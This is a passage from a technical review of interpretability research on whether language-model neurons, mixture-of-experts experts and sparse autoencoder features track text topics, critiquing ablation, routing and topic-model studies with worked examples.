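The study used attribution patching on six open models with 24 to 123 billion weights and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons. It measured the overlap between each pair of tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05 per cent, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons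 than expected by chance.

The researchers then clustered the 46 tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels, and cut the result into four clusters. The ARI between these clusters and the four domains was 0.78. This score is high, but it measures how well the method grouped tasks rather than texts, and the researchers set the number of clusters to match the number of domains.

To test whether the models use these neurons, Han and colleagues silenced one task's neurons while the model did another task. They replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on the alternative version of the prompt. Average accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were from different domains. The contrast appeared in all six models. It was weakest for social reasoning, where the losses were 7.9 and 2.0 points, a difference that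 was not statistically significant.

The size of the losses depends on the replacement. An activation from the alternative prompt does more than remove information, because it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues set the neurons to zero in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the losses were much smaller:

| Loss of accuracy in percentage points | Alternative values, same domain | Alternative values, other domains | Zero, same domain | Zero, other domains |
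|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The separation between domains also weakens as the sets grow. With the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. In Qwen2.5-32B, silencing these larger sets lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. This is further evidence against assigning every neuron to a group, as IterD does.

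### Could similar prompts explain the result?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical ones mention objects and materials. A model might therefore use the same neurons for tasks within a domain without doing any particular kind of reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks again using four measures of similarity between the prompts. Word counts gave an ARI of 0.12, Qwen2.5-32B's input token embeddings gave 0.04, GloVe word embeddings gave 0.36, and SBERT, a separate model that represents whole sentences, gave 0.39. All are well below the 0.78 from neuron overlap.

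Two tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. This held under all four measures of similarity, but the extra overlap was much smaller with SBERT (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the others (0.38 to 0.47). The meaning of the prompts therefore seems to explain a good part of the pattern, but not all of it.

The remainder may not be reasoning, because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. Each gives two solved examples followed by a new case, and asks for a one-word outcome such as "floats" or "sinks". The similarity measures capture some of this, but they may miss how the template affects neurons at the final token, where Han and colleagues measured them. Testing physical tasks in several formats would help to show whether the template explains the remainder.

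As a further control, the researchers ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It got both versions of a problem right in 77 per cent of cases for language, but in only 3 to 9 per cent for the three kinds of reasoning, where guessing would give 25 per cent. On the reasoning problems, it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. The overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.57.

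Han and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on a model's ability to do the tasks and is not a product of the prompts. The comparison with GPT-2 rules out the simplest prompt-based explanation, that the prompts would produce the same pattern in any model. But GPT-2 also represents meaning less well than the large models do, so the separation could come from their better representation of the subject matter rather than from reasoning. The overlaps in GPT-2 are also noisy because it has only about 37,000 neurons, so the top 0.1 per cent is just 37.

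Even if the four domains are real, they would make odd topic labels. A report on a shipwreck and a recipe for meringue both involve physical reasoning, and a history of mathematics may involve no formal reasoning.

### Separating the topic from the pattern

In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) silenced neurons for subjects such as ecology and politics. He was mainly interested in relational patterns that occur in many subjects, such as the tipping point, where a system changes abruptly once it passes a threshold. He argues that models have different but overlapping sets of neurons for the pattern, the topic and the language of a text.

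He worked with Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 1.1 million neurons. Each group contained 40,000 to 53,000 of them, or about 4 per cent. He gave the model a short text and asked it to name the pattern and the subject area. Then he set one group's activations to zero throughout the text and the answer, and asked again. As a control, he silenced random neurons, at least as many in every layer as the group had there.

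One text describes an ecosystem that collapses when stress passes a critical load:

| Neurons silenced | Pattern named | Topic named |
|---|---|---|
| None | Critical transition | Ecosystem resilience |
| Tipping point | The Dunning-Kruger effect | Ecological nonsense |
| Ecology | Critical phenomenon | Biophysics |

Silencing the tipping-point neurons removed the pattern and left ecology, while silencing the ecology neurons did the opposite. Silencing random neurons changed neither answer. Nordfors shows 14 texts for four patterns, including one in Chinese and one in Japanese. Only two of the 14 include the reverse test, in which he silenced the topic neurons.

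This single-author preprint describes the most direct attempt to remove a topic while leaving something else intact, but the evidence is weak. The author does not disclose how he built the neuron sets. He released the sets and the code, so others can repeat the silencing, but they can't build a set for a new topic or check whether the method used the test texts. He also wrote the test texts himself and selected the examples after running all of them. He says that silencing a pattern's neurons removed the pattern in most texts and that the topic survived less often, but he gives no figures for either. He calls the paper a proof of existence, and the selected examples do show that the separation can occur, but they come nowhere near supporting his suggestion that this structure is the mechanism of a model's intelligence.

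Some of the examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. With the tipping-point neurons silenced, the model said that the ecosystem text contained fabricated terms and mechanisms that don't exist in ecology. Nordfors counts the topic as preserved, but the model had clearly lost more than the name of a pattern. For a text about preprint servers, the model normally answered "network effects", which it explained as a self-reinforcing cycle. After silencing, it answered "self-feeding loop" and gave much the same explanation. The automatic scoring, which compares each answer with the centres of groups of similar answers, still counted this as a lost pattern.

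The other reverse test used a text that compares a deadlocked legislature to a pile of grains that locks into a rigid shape. With the politics neurons silenced, the model interpreted the text as being about the physics of solids. This mistake is easy to make because the text is so full of physical language. An ordinary news report about the same legislature would be a harder and more useful test.

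### What a selective loss proves

A drop in performance on a topic's own texts is not enough to show that the silenced neurons are specific to that topic. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing the 5 per cent of neurons most active on medical text reduced medical performance by 62.6 per cent. If those neurons are active on all text, silencing them might reduce performance on history just as much. The researcher also has to test other topics, then silence another topic's neurons and check whether performance falls more on that topic than on medicine.

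Silencing experiments also need a control group, because removing any neurons may do some harm. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports a negligible effect from silencing random neurons, and *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) makes a similar comparison with neurons of low importance. Both are rather weak controls. Random neurons, for instance, are mostly less active than selected ones, so zeroing them changes less. A fairer comparison is to silence equally active neurons that belong to another topic. Nordfors made this kind of comparison with patterns instead of topics, and silencing another pattern's neurons left the original pattern intact in the ten English texts he tested.

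If a group passes all these tests, the model uses it for something that the topic's texts require and the other tested texts don't. A correlation between activations and labels can't show this. The group's name may still be incomplete, because silencing the group might also impair the model on kinds of text that the researchers didn't try.

Silencing Armstrong and colleagues' code neurons damaged predictions on code and hardly affected those on English, Spanish or Chinese. But it also reduced accuracy on arithmetic word problems written in English, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than silencing random neurons did. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that tasks in mathematics and code share neurons. A text labeller that named these neurons "code" could easily mislabel a page of arithmetic.

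Testing the most plausible alternatives can improve the name given to a group of neurons. For example, neurons that seem specific to a culture may respond only to its language. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* tests this by removing the language neurons from the culture set, and finds that the remaining neurons still account for about 76 per cent of the set's effect on cultural texts. The same method could separate neurons that respond to a topic from those that respond to its usual format or vocabulary.

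Finding no loss is also hard to interpret, because other neurons may carry the same information and let the model manage without the group. Tang and colleagues reported that silencing their language neurons harmed that language, but according to Armstrong and colleagues, Le and Li (2026) later found almost no language-specific effect from the same kind of neurons. Different ways of ranking neurons can also give different results. Armstrong and colleagues chose neurons by the average size of their activation instead of how often it exceeds zero, and found very large effects.

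A neuron group can be useful for labelling texts without being necessary to the model. Neuron B in the table above would detect plurals very well, even though silencing it would not change the verb. But neurons that strongly affect an exam answer at its final token may have unremarkable average activations over an ordinary article, which would make them poor labels.

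## Do the experts in mixture-of-experts models divide text by topic?

The designers of a mixture-of-experts model divide its neurons into groups, called experts, before training, so the groups can't be a by-product of a clustering method. A small network called a router sends each token to a few of these experts. Training determines what each expert responds to, and researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether those responses have much to do with topics.

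### How a router works

The router multiplies the list of numbers that represents a token by a table of learned weights, which gives each of the N experts a score s. It turns the scores into routing weights that add up to one:

g_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_N))

The router then keeps the few experts with the largest weights, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its expert's weight. With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the router keeps two experts, the layer's output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. Some models first rescale these two weights to add up to one.

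Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model, has 128 experts of 768 neurons in each of its 48 layers, and its routers select eight experts per layer for every token. A thousand-token article therefore involves 8,000 selections in each layer. Since every text uses several experts, we can measure the share of its selections that goes to each one and use these shares like group scores.

Developers usually add a training penalty that discourages the router from overusing some experts, because the others would otherwise learn little. This works against a neat division by topic, since a common topic has to be spread over several experts and rare topics have to share one. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) add in *RouterInterp* that if a training batch covers only a few subjects, the penalty pushes the router to spread each subject over all the experts. This effect seems less important for OLMoE, an open model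 with 64 experts per layer, because its batches of four million tokens could hold 4,000 articles of a thousand tokens each. It could still matter if the developers calculated the penalty on small parts of each batch.

### The dispute over topics and tokens

The dispute goes back to the 2024 report on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI with eight experts per layer. Its developers compared how the router assigned experts to text from different parts of the Pile, a large collection that includes code from GitHub, scientific papers from ArXiv and medical research from PubMed. They found no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic", as quoted by Lasy and colleagues, and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic.

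In the same year, the OpenMoE paper linked routing in another model to the identity of the token. If routing depended only on the token, "cell" would go to the same experts in a biology paper and in a report on prisons. However, the OLMoE paper reported in 2025 that some of that model's experts were used more for text from particular domains.

Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer, using about ten million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert, they divided each part's share of the expert's tokens by its share of the whole collection. If GitHub makes up 10 per cent of the collection but 30 per cent of an expert's tokens, the ratio is 3. Most ratios were close to or below 1. Some of the randomly chosen experts they plotted had high ratios for GitHub or ArXiv, but the researchers gave more weight to the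 overall distribution.

This is good evidence against each source having a dedicated expert, but weaker evidence against experts that specialise in topics, because arXiv covers both astronomy and economics, and an expert on medicine could process text from PubMed, web pages and court rulings. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant domains may cut across the parts of the Pile. A few experts with strong preferences would be useful for labelling texts even if the rest had none.

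They also tested how well the token alone predicts the routing. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the experts in one layer:

| Information used to predict the experts | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, which can reflect context | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Token identity explains much of the routing in OLMoE, even though its developers also reported domain preferences among its experts. The two findings are compatible because topics have their own vocabulary. An expert that receives "enzyme" and "protein" will get many of its tokens from biology texts, even if the router ignores context.

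### Narrow topics or narrow tasks?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reject both accounts and describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX.

To avoid imposing human categories, the researchers derived their domains from the model's output embeddings. Each token in the vocabulary has one of these lists of numbers, which the model uses to calculate how likely that token is to come next. The researchers used k-means to group the embeddings into between 10 and 5,000 clusters. With 10 clusters, each covers a broad subject such as biology, while with thousands, one might cover bees and honey.

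They then compared each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p is a cluster's share of the expert's tokens, q is its share of the layer's tokens, and m is the mean of p and q. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cluster in common. The researchers calculated it once for the tokens the router sends to an expert and once for the tokens the expert's output makes more probable.

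In OLMoE's late layers, the output score was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the experts in these layers perform precise tasks and do not represent broad domains. The result is evidence against experts covering a broad subject evenly, but an expert on a narrow topic would produce the same pattern.

Suppose sports words make up half of an expert's tokens but only 10 per cent of the layer's. With one cluster for sport and another for everything else, the expert's score is 0.15. Now suppose all the expert's sports words are about football, and football words make up a fifth of the layer's sports words. Splitting the sport cluster into football and other sports raises the score to 0.28, although the expert's speciality is plainly a topic.

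Some experts that Herbst and colleagues describe seem to follow topics. One in OLMoE responds to legal and patent documents, another to the rules of role-playing games, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B to the administrative geography of Iran. Others respond to chemical suffixes or to words such as "and".

The researchers obtained these descriptions by giving a language model the 20 passages in which an expert's weighted output was largest. A judge then used each description to try to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were active. Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8, but a judge that always answered "yes" would score 0.67.

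Lasy and colleagues tested the same labelling method with 15 positive and 85 negative passages per expert. Always answering "yes" on this mix gives an F1 of only 0.26. The mean F1 was 0.383 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 for OLMoE, and 19 per cent of the OLMoE descriptions scored zero because they were too narrow. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the judge's instructions were also stricter. But Lasy and colleagues point out that the original test used the passages with the highest activation, so a description could pass even if it fitted only an expert's most extreme examples.

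Herbst and colleagues also tested 30 OLMoE experts on new prompts written to match the experts' descriptions. Usually, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word, which would happen about one time in eight by chance. They also report that the router did not select the expert in 80 per cent of cases when the prompt was written for a different expert. This adds little, because OLMoE's router picks 8 of 64 experts and so leaves out the average expert 87.5 per cent of the time.

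### One expert, several subjects

A short description of an expert can fail if the expert responds to several unrelated subjects. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would select it. A language model described the features, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They argue that if an expert serves a single domain, all 20 of its features should fall into one cluster. An expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with 16.6 for random features.

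The experts are therefore more coherent than random collections, but it is too strict to expect an expert's features to fall in a single cluster. With 50 clusters, a purely medical expert's features for anatomy, diseases and surgery might well fall in three different clusters. A fairer test would compare the experts with sets of 20 features that people had chosen for one topic.

The individual examples are more convincing than the averages. One expert responds to C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices, and another to medical conditions and to electronic components. Lasy and colleagues attribute such pairings to superposition, in which subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. When they wrote descriptions covering several groups of features, the mean F1 rose to 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE.

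In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar pairings when they labelled all 128 experts in one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the layer's output. Because this output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, each active feature's activation splits exactly into a constant plus a contribution from each selected expert. They say an expert "dominates" a feature if it supplies on average at least 20 per cent of the positive contributions. By this definition, 62 per cent of the features had exactly one dominant expert.

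The router's choice of experts is, on its own, a poor guide to how much each expert contributes to a feature. The highest-weighted expert for a token had 23 per cent of the routing weight on average, but the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51 per cent of the positive contributions. The Mixtral developers counted how often the router selected each expert, which misses this difference.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 described up to 2,000 of the features that each expert dominated, then wrote a label for the expert based on the words that recurred in the descriptions. Finally, it sorted the 128 labels into groups of its own choosing:

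| Group | Experts | Example of a label |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 28 | Java and Android programming |
| Text form | 21 | Sentence endings and punctuation formatting |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 20 | Coordinate and Euclidean geometry |
| Applied science | 18 | Biomedical genetics and disease terminology |
| Language | 8 | Idioms and figurative comparisons |
| Culture and recreation | 7 | Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics |
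| Entities and identifiers | 7 | Numeric strings and identifiers |
| Safety and advice | 5 | Food recipes and ingredient descriptions |
| Commerce | 5 | Monetary amounts and pricing calculations |
| Society and law | 5 | Legal documents and proceedings |
| Time and place | 4 | Physical geography and weather |

Thirty-six of the experts are labelled by text form, language, or entities and identifiers, which are not subjects. Art appears in only one label, which also covers animals. The researchers suggest that the model has so many experts for code and mathematics because its training data contained a lot of both, but Alibaba has not disclosed the data. The result may also depend on the texts the researchers used to train the autoencoder, a quarter of which came from a collection of step-by-step reasoning.

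Some experts have a clear speciality. GPT-5.5 classified 87 per cent of the Java expert's sampled features as being about Java, compared with 2 per cent of features from other experts. For the experts on web pages, geometry and arithmetic, the shares were 79, 78 and 59 per cent. Zhuo and colleagues chose these four as illustrations, so the others may be less specialised. The labels "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness" and "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" suggest that some are. Both count as computing in the table because each expert could belong to only one group.

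### Topic neurons inside mixed experts

An expert that handles several subjects may still use different neurons for each. Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons in experts identified 58 concepts better than single neurons in ordinary models did. Their comparison favours experts, though, because it uses the best of OLMoE's 1,024 experts for each concept and tests that expert only on tokens the router sends to it.

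Zhou, Zheng and colleagues looked for domain-specific neurons more directly in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They studied four Qwen models, GLM-4.7-Flash and OLMoE, and scored each neuron's importance for a set of texts as

I = √(Σ (p × a)²) × ‖w‖

The sum is over every token in the texts. a is the neuron's activation, p is the routing weight of its expert (zero if the router didn't select it), and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of output weights, which carry the neuron's activation into the layer's output. If one neuron has a = 4 and p = 0.1, another has a = 1 and p = 0.6, and ‖w‖ is the same for both, the second contributes more, because its a × p is 0.6 and the first neuron's is 0.4.

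The researchers used nine groups of 128 texts. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of multiple-choice questions and one of open-ended text, while code had only open-ended text. They split each group in half and selected the most important 6.25 per cent of neurons in every layer for each half. Two halves of the same group shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, depending on the model. Different groups shared 15 to 24 per cent, well above the 6 per cent or so that random sets would share.

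Format also affects which neurons matter. The table gives averages over the six models and four selection rates from 1 to 12.5 per cent. The last two rows are calculated from the researchers' figures for each model.

| Texts compared | Shared neurons |
|---|---|
| Same subject and format | 64% |
| Same subject, different format | 35% |
| Different subjects, both multiple choice | 21% |
| Different subjects, both open-ended | 15% |

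Changing the format lowers the overlap by about 29 percentage points, and changing the subject lowers it by about 46. The larger effect of subject is encouraging for topic labels, but one of the "subjects" is a language, Chinese, and some of the mathematics questions are about science. In five of the six models, the two medical groups had the highest overlap of any pair at the 6.25 per cent rate, 41 to 52 per cent. Both contain material from PubMedQA, a medical collection, which may explain some of that overlap. The researchers also collected texts on finance and law, which would have been useful tests of topic, but left them out of this analysis.

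Differences in vocabulary explain only part of the result. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in every half of every group. The overlap between domains rose (from 24 to 48 per cent in OLMoE), but the gap between within-domain and cross-domain overlap kept 74 to 91 per cent of its original size. The same token therefore activates different neurons in different domains, although the surrounding text also differs in format and language.

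The choice of experts does not fully explain the differences between domains, because domains also rely on partly different neurons within the same expert. If the neurons in an expert always had the same order of importance, and medicine selected 50 of them and mathematics 30, the two domains would share all 30. Different domains would then have shared 29 to 49 per cent of their neurons at the 6.25 per cent rate, but they actually shared 15 to 24 per cent.

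The domains are also unevenly distributed across experts. To measure this, the researchers counted the neurons that they had selected for only one domain. If medicine has 10 per cent of these neurons in a layer but 30 per cent of those in one expert, that expert's enrichment for medicine is 3. They called an expert enriched if this value was above 1 and the excess was statistically significant. They then measured how often the router selected the enriched experts on new texts:

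| Model | Experts enriched for a domain | Share of the domain's own routing they receive | Share of other domains' routing they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 40% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14% | 31% | 12% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 32% | 11% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18% | 36% | 16% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23% | 27% | 23% |
| OLMoE | 17% | 30% | 17% |

Some of this preference comes from the importance formula, because a neuron gains importance only from tokens that reach its expert. When the researchers corrected for the number of tokens each expert received, the difference between the last two columns fell from 26 to 12.5 percentage points for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 3.7 to 1.9 for Qwen1.5-MoE. The difference stayed positive in all six models.

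These results largely reconcile the two sides, because experts can process a mixture of domains and still have unequal preferences among them. Token identity contributes to both patterns. But Zhou and colleagues did not apply this analysis to Mixtral, which may have too few experts for strong preferences to develop. The near absence of a preference in Qwen1.5-MoE also suggests that some of the original disagreement reflects real differences between models.

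### What an expert's label says about a text

A single expert selection is weak evidence of the topic, even in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the preference is strongest. If the nine groups supplied equal numbers of tokens, the figures above imply that about 26 per cent of the selections that go to a domain's enriched experts would come from that domain (40 / (40 + 8 × 14)), compared with 11 per cent by chance. A label based on one selection would therefore usually be wrong. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the figure would be only 13 per cent.

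A whole text gives more evidence than a single token. If about 40 per cent of a medical article's selections go to the experts enriched for medicine, compared with 14 per cent for other articles, the difference should be easy to detect. How often a label based on this share would be right depends on how much the share varies among articles in the same domain, which these group averages don't show.

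An expert's name is less reliable than its routing pattern. Zhuo and colleagues' labels describe the features an expert dominates, not the tokens it receives. For the expert labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", the tokens with the most routing weight include "the", "and" and "of". A page about knee exercises, a page about binary search and a text on neither subject could all use this expert heavily. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to look at other experts, or at the individual neurons and features inside this one.

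## Do sparse autoencoder features give better topics than neurons?

An expert that responds to both knee exercises and binary search probably carries more specific signals, but they may be spread over many of its neurons. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to separate such signals into features. Researchers have built topic models from these features, and on short or abstract texts they do clearly better than word-based topic models when a language model is the judge. They match human categories about as well as word-based models do. It is harder to say whether they beat groups of neurons, because the main studies did not test this.

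### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a list of feature activations f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

In the simplest case, σ again turns negative sums into zero. Each feature has one encoder weight for every number in x, so its value can depend on all of them. Each feature also has a direction, the pattern of activations it adds to the reconstruction x̂.

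There are usually more features than numbers in x, so the network could rebuild x easily by using many features at a time. The loss discourages this:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises total feature activation, with weight λ. Some versions penalise the number of active features instead.

Suppose, as in the matrix factorisation example, that each unit of sport adds 1 to neurons 1 and 2 and each unit of law adds 1 to neurons 2 and 3. A token with two units of sport and one of law then has activations of 2, 3 and 1. An encoder can recover the amount of sport with weights of 2/3, 1/3 and −1/3, since (4 + 3 − 1) / 3 = 2. One feature per neuron would also rebuild the activations exactly, but with three active features instead of two.

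The negative weight is the sport feature's main theoretical advantage over a neuron group. On a purely legal token, neurons 1, 2 and 3 have activations of 0, 1 and 1. Averaging neurons 1 and 2 gives the token a sport score of 0.5, because neuron 2 also responds to law. The sport feature subtracts neuron 3's activation, which brings the score to 0.

Real sparse autoencoder features don't always respond to a single concept, though *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as highly monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one kind of input. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown patterns, is more careful. It calls a feature interpretable only if its values track the presence of a single concept, which allows for features that don't.

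Even a fairly specific feature may cover only part of a concept or extend beyond it. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a single feature identified one-star Yelp reviews with an F1 of 0.541, and requiring three features to be active together raised the F1 to 0.590. For photographs of tench, a type of fish, combining five features raised the F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. Features may therefore need grouping for some of the same reasons that neurons do.

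### Topics read from a model's weights

In *Disentangling Transformer Language Models as Superposed Topic Models*, Lim and Lauw (2023) looked for topics in GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA without training an autoencoder. They set one neuron to 1 and the others in its layer to 0, then calculated which tokens this made more or less likely. They pooled the words at either extreme, typically a few hundred.

A pool often mixes several subjects, so they separated the subjects using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often words occur together. They linked words that had high NPMI in Wikipedia, split the pool into smaller sets, and chose the ten words in each set that fitted together best. One neuron in the smallest GPT-2 produced six topics. One contained "wholesale", "price" and "demand", another "pale", "black" and "white", and a third "trophy" and "competition".

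This search will find some related words in almost any large pool, so Lim and Lauw also ran it on 50,000 random pools. The best topic in a random pool had an average NPMI of 0.145, compared with 0.20 to 0.23 for the words that neurons promote in the smallest and largest GPT-2 models. The result for LLaMA was much weaker. Even when the calculation followed a neuron's effect through all the later layers, the best topics averaged 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.099 for random pools. The average over all topics was no better than random.

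They then used these topics to describe collections of texts. Each token counted as a vote for the neurons it activated most, and an algorithm chose 20 topics from the neurons with enough votes. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old online discussion posts, the topics had an NPMI of 0.16 to 0.20, compared with 0.085 for the best competing model. This lead is hard to interpret because the algorithm chose topics for their high NPMI in the same collection. Lim and Lauw applied the same selection to two of the competing models, but they had already built every GPT-2 topic to have a high NPMI in Wikipedia. They also didn't test whether the topics suited individual posts.

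The "neurons" in this last test were positions in the hidden state, not units of the feed-forward blocks. Most work on features also starts from the hidden state or a summary of the whole document. Any comparison with neuron groups therefore has to separate the benefit of the autoencoder from that of using different activations.

### Counting features as if they were words

Zheng and colleagues call their method a mechanistic topic model. They ran each document through the first ten layers of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features to analyse the hidden state at every token. A language model had already written a short description of each feature.

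Latent Dirichlet allocation needs counts, but a feature's activation can take any value from zero upwards. Zheng and colleagues therefore count the tokens in each document on which a feature's activation exceeds a threshold, set at the 80th percentile of that feature's nonzero activations in the autoencoder's training data.

The table below applies this to an invented headline, "Striker refused visa, misses cup final", with three features and made-up thresholds.

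| Token | Sports competitions (threshold 3) | Immigration status (threshold 8) | Refusals (threshold 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striker | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| refused | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| visa | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| misses | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| cup | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| final | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Count** | **3** | **1** | **2** |

An activation of 4 counts towards sport, but one of 5 doesn't count towards immigration, because the immigration feature usually has larger values and so has a higher threshold. "Visa" counts once towards immigration and once towards refusals. The counts don't reflect how far a value exceeds the threshold, so the word's activation of 14 adds no more than an activation of 9 would. A subject also isn't counted if its feature stays just below the threshold throughout a text.

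Before fitting a topic model, Zheng and colleagues remove features that are active in more than 1 per cent of the autoencoder's training data or in more than 90 per cent of the collection's documents. They also use GPT-4o mini to remove features whose descriptions concern grammar, text formatting, common function words, programming or mathematics, which leaves about 8,750 features. They call this filtering crucial and report that the topic models do poorly without it.

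The result's resemblance to a list of topics is less surprising given that a language model had already filtered out many of the features that respond to form. Sensitivity to form caused serious problems for clusters and experts. The filter also removed programming and mathematics, so a collection of tutorials or papers on those subjects would need a different filter.

Latent Dirichlet allocation then treats the headline as a six-word text in which "sports competitions" occurs three times, "refusals" twice and "immigration status" once. Each topic gives a probability for every feature instead of every word.

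They adapted two other topic models in the same way. The embedded topic model represents topics and words as points in the same space, and their version uses Gemma's activation space. BERTopic clusters vectors that summarize documents, and they built each vector by adding up the features' directions, each weighted by its count.

### Results on eight collections

GPT-4.1 judged how well topics from the three mechanistic models and their word-based counterparts suited the documents. Each pair was compared on eight collections, with topics shown both as lists and as one-sentence summaries, giving 48 comparisons. The mechanistic model had the higher Elo score in 42 of them. In half of the 48, it led by at least 100 points; a 100-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 64 per cent.

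The size of the lead depended heavily on the texts. It averaged 195 points on short Reddit comments, poems and creative stories, the three collections that Zheng and colleagues had expected to be hard. The average on the other five, calculated from their scores, was 54 points. For example, both versions of latent Dirichlet allocation gave a religious topic to Phillis Wheatley's poem about being brought from Africa to America. The word-based version added two broad poetic themes, while the mechanistic one added a topic on race and cultural identity and another on history and civic life.

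Short texts contain few words for a word-based model to use. After preprocessing, the average Reddit comment contained 7 words for the word-based models and 40 tokens for the mechanistic ones. The mechanistic models' advantage may come partly from using more of each comment and partly from the features themselves. On poems, the judge's attention to emotion and style may also have favoured features.

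On congressional bills, the word-based models beat the mechanistic models in all three comparisons that showed topics as lists, but in only one of the three that used one-sentence summaries. Zheng and colleagues attribute the list results to feature descriptions that were less specific than keywords. In one example, the judge preferred "primary and secondary education systems and funding" to a vaguer topic about educational policy.

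Coherence scores, which GPT-4.1 also supplied, were mixed. On the five standard collections, word-based models had the higher rating in 9 of 15 pairs. On 20 Newsgroups, for example, BERTopic's topics averaged 2.87 out of 3, compared with 2.58 for its mechanistic version. The mechanistic models scored higher on the intrusion test in 14 of 15 pairs, but the tasks differed slightly. An intruding feature description contains several words, so it gives the judge more information than a single intruding word.

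Agreement with human categories bears most directly on labelling texts, and here the features have no general advantage. The table gives P1, the measure that combines a cluster's precision and recall, for the three collections with subject labels:

| Collection | LDA: words | LDA: features | Embedded topic model: words | Embedded topic model: features | BERTopic: words | BERTopic: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
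| 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Congressional bills | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The word-based version of latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) scores higher in six of the nine pairs, and its normalised mutual information is higher in the same six. Many of the differences are small, so Zheng and colleagues' word "comparable" is fair. This evidence gives little reason to prefer features for sorting news or legislation into familiar categories.

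Features seem to make latent Dirichlet allocation more repeatable. Zheng and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starts and compared the 500 highest-scoring documents for each topic matched across runs. On a scale where 0 means the same documents in the same order and 1 means no overlap, the average distance on the standard collections was 0.74 with words and 0.48 with features. Features did not make BERTopic more repeatable.

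### New topics or new descriptions?

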